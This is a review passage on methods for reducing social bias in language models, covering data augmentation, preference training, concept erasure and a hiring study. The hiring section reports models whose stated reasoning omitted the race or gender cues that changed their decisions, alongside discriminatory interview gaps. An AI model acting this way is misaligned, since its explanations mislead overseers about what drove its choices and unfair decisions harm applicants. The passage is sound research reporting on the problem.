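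In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this. They swapped the gendered words in news commentary and had Llama 3 8B rewrite each sentence with more context. To debias a smaller model, they measured its uncertainty about the meaning of each rewrite, discarded the 30% with the highest uncertainty, and trained the model on the rest.

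The table shows scores on StereoSet. The stereotype score is the percentage of items where the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, so a score of 50 means it prefers each equally often. The language score is the percentage of items where it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

| | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, plain swaps | 58.6 | 68.4 |
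| BERT, swaps with context | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swaps | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, swaps with context | 56.1 | 75.3 |

The new version kept most of the language ability that plain swaps lost. It also reduced stereotyping a little more, but a lot remained. GPT-2's stereotype score moved about halfway to 50, and BERT's only about a fifth of the way.

A score near 50 can also mean that a model has stopped working properly. After INLP, an older method that removes gender information from BERT's representations, BERT had a stereotype score of 49.2, close to the ideal of 50, but its language score was 50.3. Choosing at random would give 50 on both.

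The measured bias also depends on the test. On CrowS-Pairs, another collection of stereotyped sentences, GPT-2 looked nearly unbiased even before debiasing, with a score of 51.5. All the models in the study were small, and the swaps covered only men and women.

### Training on preferences about bias

Preference training may make a model more biased, but developers can also use it to reduce bias. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), they collect pairs of answers, one less biased than the other, and train the model to make the less biased answer more likely and the other less likely. The model learns only from these fixed pairs.

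In *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the model writes its own answer and a reward model scores it. A second model, the critic, estimates the expected score, and training reinforces answers that score above it. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) drops the critic and compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers, using the advantage formula given earlier for verifiable rewards.

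Suppose a prompt invites a sexist reply and all four of a model's answers are biased, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, where a higher score means less bias. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the last answer more likely because it is the least biased, so the model can improve without ever having written a good answer.

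Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) compared the three methods in *BiasGRPO*, using about 21,000 prompts and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that had never been through preference training. To build the reward model, they had three commercial language models take turns picking the most and least biased of four sentences, then trained a small model to predict scores based on those choices.

GRPO did best on all the tests of bias and toxicity, and the model's score on a test of common misconceptions rose too. PPO's critic barely improved during training, which probably made its estimates unreliable. However, some of the sentences used to train the reward model came from BBQ, which was also one of the tests. That may have favored GRPO over DPO, which didn't use the reward model. The reward model's scores also correlated at only 0.47 with Perspective's scores for attacks on identity groups, although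 the other bias classifiers did worse.

For distributional bias, the bigger problem is that the reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't give a harmless story about a male surgeon a lower score for being one of many. A developer could instead reward a group of stories for its mix of characters, but Reddy and colleagues didn't try this.

It would also require knowing which group each story features. *C2PO* (2025) points out that methods for making preference training fairer often depend on expensive group labels or hand-picked data.

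### Erasing a direction from the activations

Researchers can also edit a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. Language models often represent a concept such as gender approximately as a direction in their activations. To find the direction, a researcher runs the model on texts about women and texts about men, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The edit is

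x′ = x − (x·u − b)u

Here x is an activation, u is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and x·u is how far x lies along that direction. The target b is usually halfway between the two groups.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) for texts about women and (0, 0) for texts about men. The difference, (4, 3), has a length of 5, so u is (0.8, 0.6). The halfway point is (2, 1.5), which gives b = 2 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 2.5.

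One text about a woman is at (5, 1). Its position along the direction is 5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 4.6, which is 2.1 above the target, so the edit subtracts 2.1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.68, 1.26).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average for women | (4, 3) | (2, 1.5) |
| Average for men | (0, 0) | (2, 1.5) |
| One text about a woman | (5, 1) | (3.32, −0.26) |

The two groups now have the same average. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this is exactly when a linear classifier can do no better, as measured by the usual training losses, than making the same guess for every text. The main step is to show that a linear classifier's average loss can't be lower than it would be if every text were replaced by its group's average. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes all the texts identical, so the classifier must make the same guess for each.

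Many edits make the averages equal. The paper also derives the one that changes the activations least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. To erase a concept from a whole network, the researchers apply the edit at each layer in turn.

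A nonlinear classifier may still find the concept. Suppose that, after the edit, texts about men all sit at 0 along some other direction, while half of the texts about women sit at −2 and half at +2. Both averages are 0, but a classifier that measures distance from 0 can separate the groups perfectly. Language models contain many nonlinear steps, so later layers could use such a pattern.

### When the group is linked to the task

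Erasure is harder when group membership is linked to something the model needs. Suppose a model represents job applicants with two numbers: a qualification score, which is 10 for qualified applicants and 0 for others, and a gender marker, which is 1 for men and 0 for women. In our invented data, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified, so men average 8 on the score and women average 2.

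Erasing one direction leaves a single combination of the two numbers. If that combination still depends on the qualification, the averages for men and women match only if it is a multiple of

qualification score − 6 × marker

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| Women | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The averages are equal, but among qualified applicants the number reveals each person's gender. A model that selected applicants by this number would choose a woman over an equally qualified man.

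*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that this conflict is general. If a group is associated with a task, equalizing the overall averages either destroys the linear signal for the task or leaves the group detectable among people who have the same task label. The paper's alternative removes only the differences between groups within each label. In the example, it would keep the scores at 10 and 0 for both men and women, and leave the overall averages at 8 and 2. Choosing between the two methods means choosing a reference distribution, either equal averages or the averages that the qualifications imply.

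The experiments used images instead of text. After standard erasure on chest X-rays, one could still detect whether patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube. The new method recovered most of the accuracy lost through standard erasure, with about the same leakage. The proof applies to any kind of data, but the size of the effect may differ in language models.

### Instructions and internal editing in hiring

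A much easier option is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared this with internal editing. They gave models résumés whose names suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the applicant. The prompts included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed explanation of fair hiring.

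In simple prompts, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates to about two percentage points or less in all four open models tested.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, even though the instructions were the same. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

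Every gap that appeared favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Meta's text mentions people "from all backgrounds", but removing such phrases made little difference.

The gap disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. A verifier that read each explanation would therefore have missed the bias that a paired test exposed.

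For the internal edit, they used synthetic text to find directions for race and gender, then applied the formula above at every layer and token. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and below one point in most.

The edit also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership in a college's alumni network. The models had favored applicants linked to historically Black colleges, such as Howard, over those linked to colleges such as Georgetown. Removing names from résumés would not have prevented this bias, and a paired test that swapped only names would have missed it.

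The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In early trials, the Gemma 3 models could not give valid answers when the edit set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint.

These results are impressive, but they cover only two racial groups and two genders. The prompts also generally lacked the detailed job descriptions that most real employers would provide. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to erase race from smaller models, which cut bias by only about half and worked poorly with new prompt templates. They aimed to neutralize hiring decisions, not every association with gender, and they didn't test whether the same edit would change how often a model portrays a surgeon as a man.

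### Bias that training hides

Fine-tuning can remove a bias from the behavior that developers test and leave it elsewhere, as one would expect if Resnik is right that later training can't cleanly separate harmful associations from useful ones. *Dialect vs Demographics* summarizes the best-known example, from Hofmann and colleagues (2024). Models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named their race, but judged speakers negatively when only their dialect implied it. The gap was especially large in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

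*Dialect vs Demographics* also reports a new experiment on two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The researchers asked for one-sentence continuations of 2,219 openings from Wikipedia. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man, and in others the instruction was written in African American or Singaporean English.

Saying "I'm Black" led to more refusals, while using a dialect reduced refusals to almost zero. Responses to dialect prompts were closer to the original Wikipedia text than responses to standard English prompts were, but contained more negative content, particularly about politics and religion.

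The models Hofmann tested judged dialect speakers more harshly, while these models answered them more readily and with less caution. In both cases, naming a group had a different effect from suggesting it through dialect, which would make sense if safety training focused on explicit labels. The newer evidence is limited, though. The African American English instruction began with "Yo" and was much more casual than the standard one, so informality could explain part of the difference. The researchers also wrote the instructions with a language model's help instead of recruiting native speakers.

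Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias inside three small open models. They found a direction for expertise by comparing statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with statements from beginners. Adding this direction to Gemma 2 2B's activations raised the share of job applicants it accepted from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%. The direction therefore affects decisions, at least when researchers add or subtract it.

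They then asked work-related questions as different kinds of users and measured how far the activations lay along the direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores were higher for users who called themselves White or Black than for those who called themselves Hispanic or Asian. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender. In a separate hiring test, acceptance rates didn't differ significantly between groups.

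This could mean that the model has a bias that only certain prompts would bring out, or that the internal difference is too small to matter. Reading level is also a crude measure, because an answer could be condescending without using shorter words. The evidence for the internal differences isn't entirely clear either, because a caption in the paper describes the differences by race and gender as not significant.

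Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair groups with traits. In one version, they told a model to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the other way round, and then to sort a single name. Because the prompt specified the rule, they measured how many reasoning tokens the model wrote before answering.

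Four of the five models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, usually wrote more when the rule went against the stereotype. For o3-mini, the average increase was 53%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse in all the race and gender tests.

The models also differed in when they refused. Of o3-mini's refusals, 85% came when the rule contradicted the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when the rule matched it. Refusing sensitive requests can therefore skew two models' outputs in opposite directions.

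Extra reasoning isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice, because the models may simply need more steps to follow an unusual rule. All five also wrote more when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. These models are also more than a year old, and using more reasoning to reach the same answer does no obvious harm to the person the answer is about.

Reasoning can help as well. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models by having them match words with groups. For career and family words, the score would be

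share of career words matched with men + share of family words matched with women − 1

A model that made 90% of the first matches and 80% of the second would score 0.7, and a model with no overall lean would score 0. Letting the models reason reduced this kind of bias, but not in every case. The hiring study also gives reason for caution, because reasoning removed the racial gap under one set of instructions but not under a stricter one.

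### Correcting before or after pretraining

In the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues argued that developers may do better to address many harms after pretraining. Large models are expensive to retrain, so mistakes during pretraining take a long time to fix, while developers can change fine-tuning or monitoring quickly. Speed matters because facts, social values and knowledge about how to reduce harm all change.

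They also argued that the right behavior depends on the application. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, but a translation system may have to reproduce it accurately. One company might even use the same model to write text and to detect abuse. The text it writes should contain no abuse, but removing abusive text before pretraining can make the model worse at detecting it.

This isn't quite an argument for external verification, because their later corrections include fine-tuning, which changes the model. They also wanted to deal with some problems earlier, and thought pretraining could address leaks of private information and poor performance for some languages and social groups. For example, if the training data contains little text in a dialect, a filter can reject a bad answer in that dialect but can't teach the model to understand it.

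Their argument holds only if later correction works for the particular harm, which has to be tested by experiment. If correction fails, the mistake stays until someone trains the next model. Some models kept a hidden dialect prejudice after training on human feedback, which suggests that this can happen.

The case for changing the model is strongest when a bias can appear in too many contexts for anyone to anticipate. Karvonen and Marks make this argument about hiring, where the combinations of jobs, employers and résumés are practically endless. An edit to the model's representation of race doesn't require a separate rule for each combination.

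| | Checking outputs | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Extra work for every output | Mostly a single large cost |
| Coverage | What the verifier or audit measures | What the new data, rewards or edits affect |
| Side effects | Lost or delayed outputs, uneven false alarms | Weaker abilities, new or hidden skews |
| New settings | Errors can rise unnoticed | Fine-tuning may not carry over, and edits vary |

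Whether debiasing the model takes less compute than filtering its output depends on how much people use it. Raising women's share of surgeon stories from 10% to 50% by rejecting drafts takes five drafts per story on average, four more than an unfiltered model needs. If debiasing took as much compute as a million drafts (an invented figure), it would use less compute than filtering after 250,000 stories. But if software can put the surgeon's gender in the prompt, debiasing would save little compute.

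The choice between removing bias from the model and checking its outputs can also depend on access. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't edit its activations, so it has to rely on prompts and checks. A developer that releases a model's weights can't rely on a filter, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

The side effects depend a lot on the method. Filtering the training data in the 2021 DeepMind experiment weakened the whole model and widened the gap between dialects, whereas the hiring edit had only small side effects in most models. A developer can often switch off a bad filter on a running model within minutes and can also easily remove an edit that runs alongside the model, but undoing a round of training means going back to an earlier version.

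The hiring study is the most encouraging evidence that editing can work in new settings, because directions from synthetic text worked on real résumés. However, it compared the edit with instructions, not with a verifier that checked the decisions. The paired test proposed earlier would work with any model, but running it on each decision would double the number of calls. A test that changed only names would also miss clues such as the applicant's college.

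A developer who changes the model still needs a batch audit to find out whether the change worked. A good result for one kind of prompt wouldn't show that the bias was gone for other kinds.
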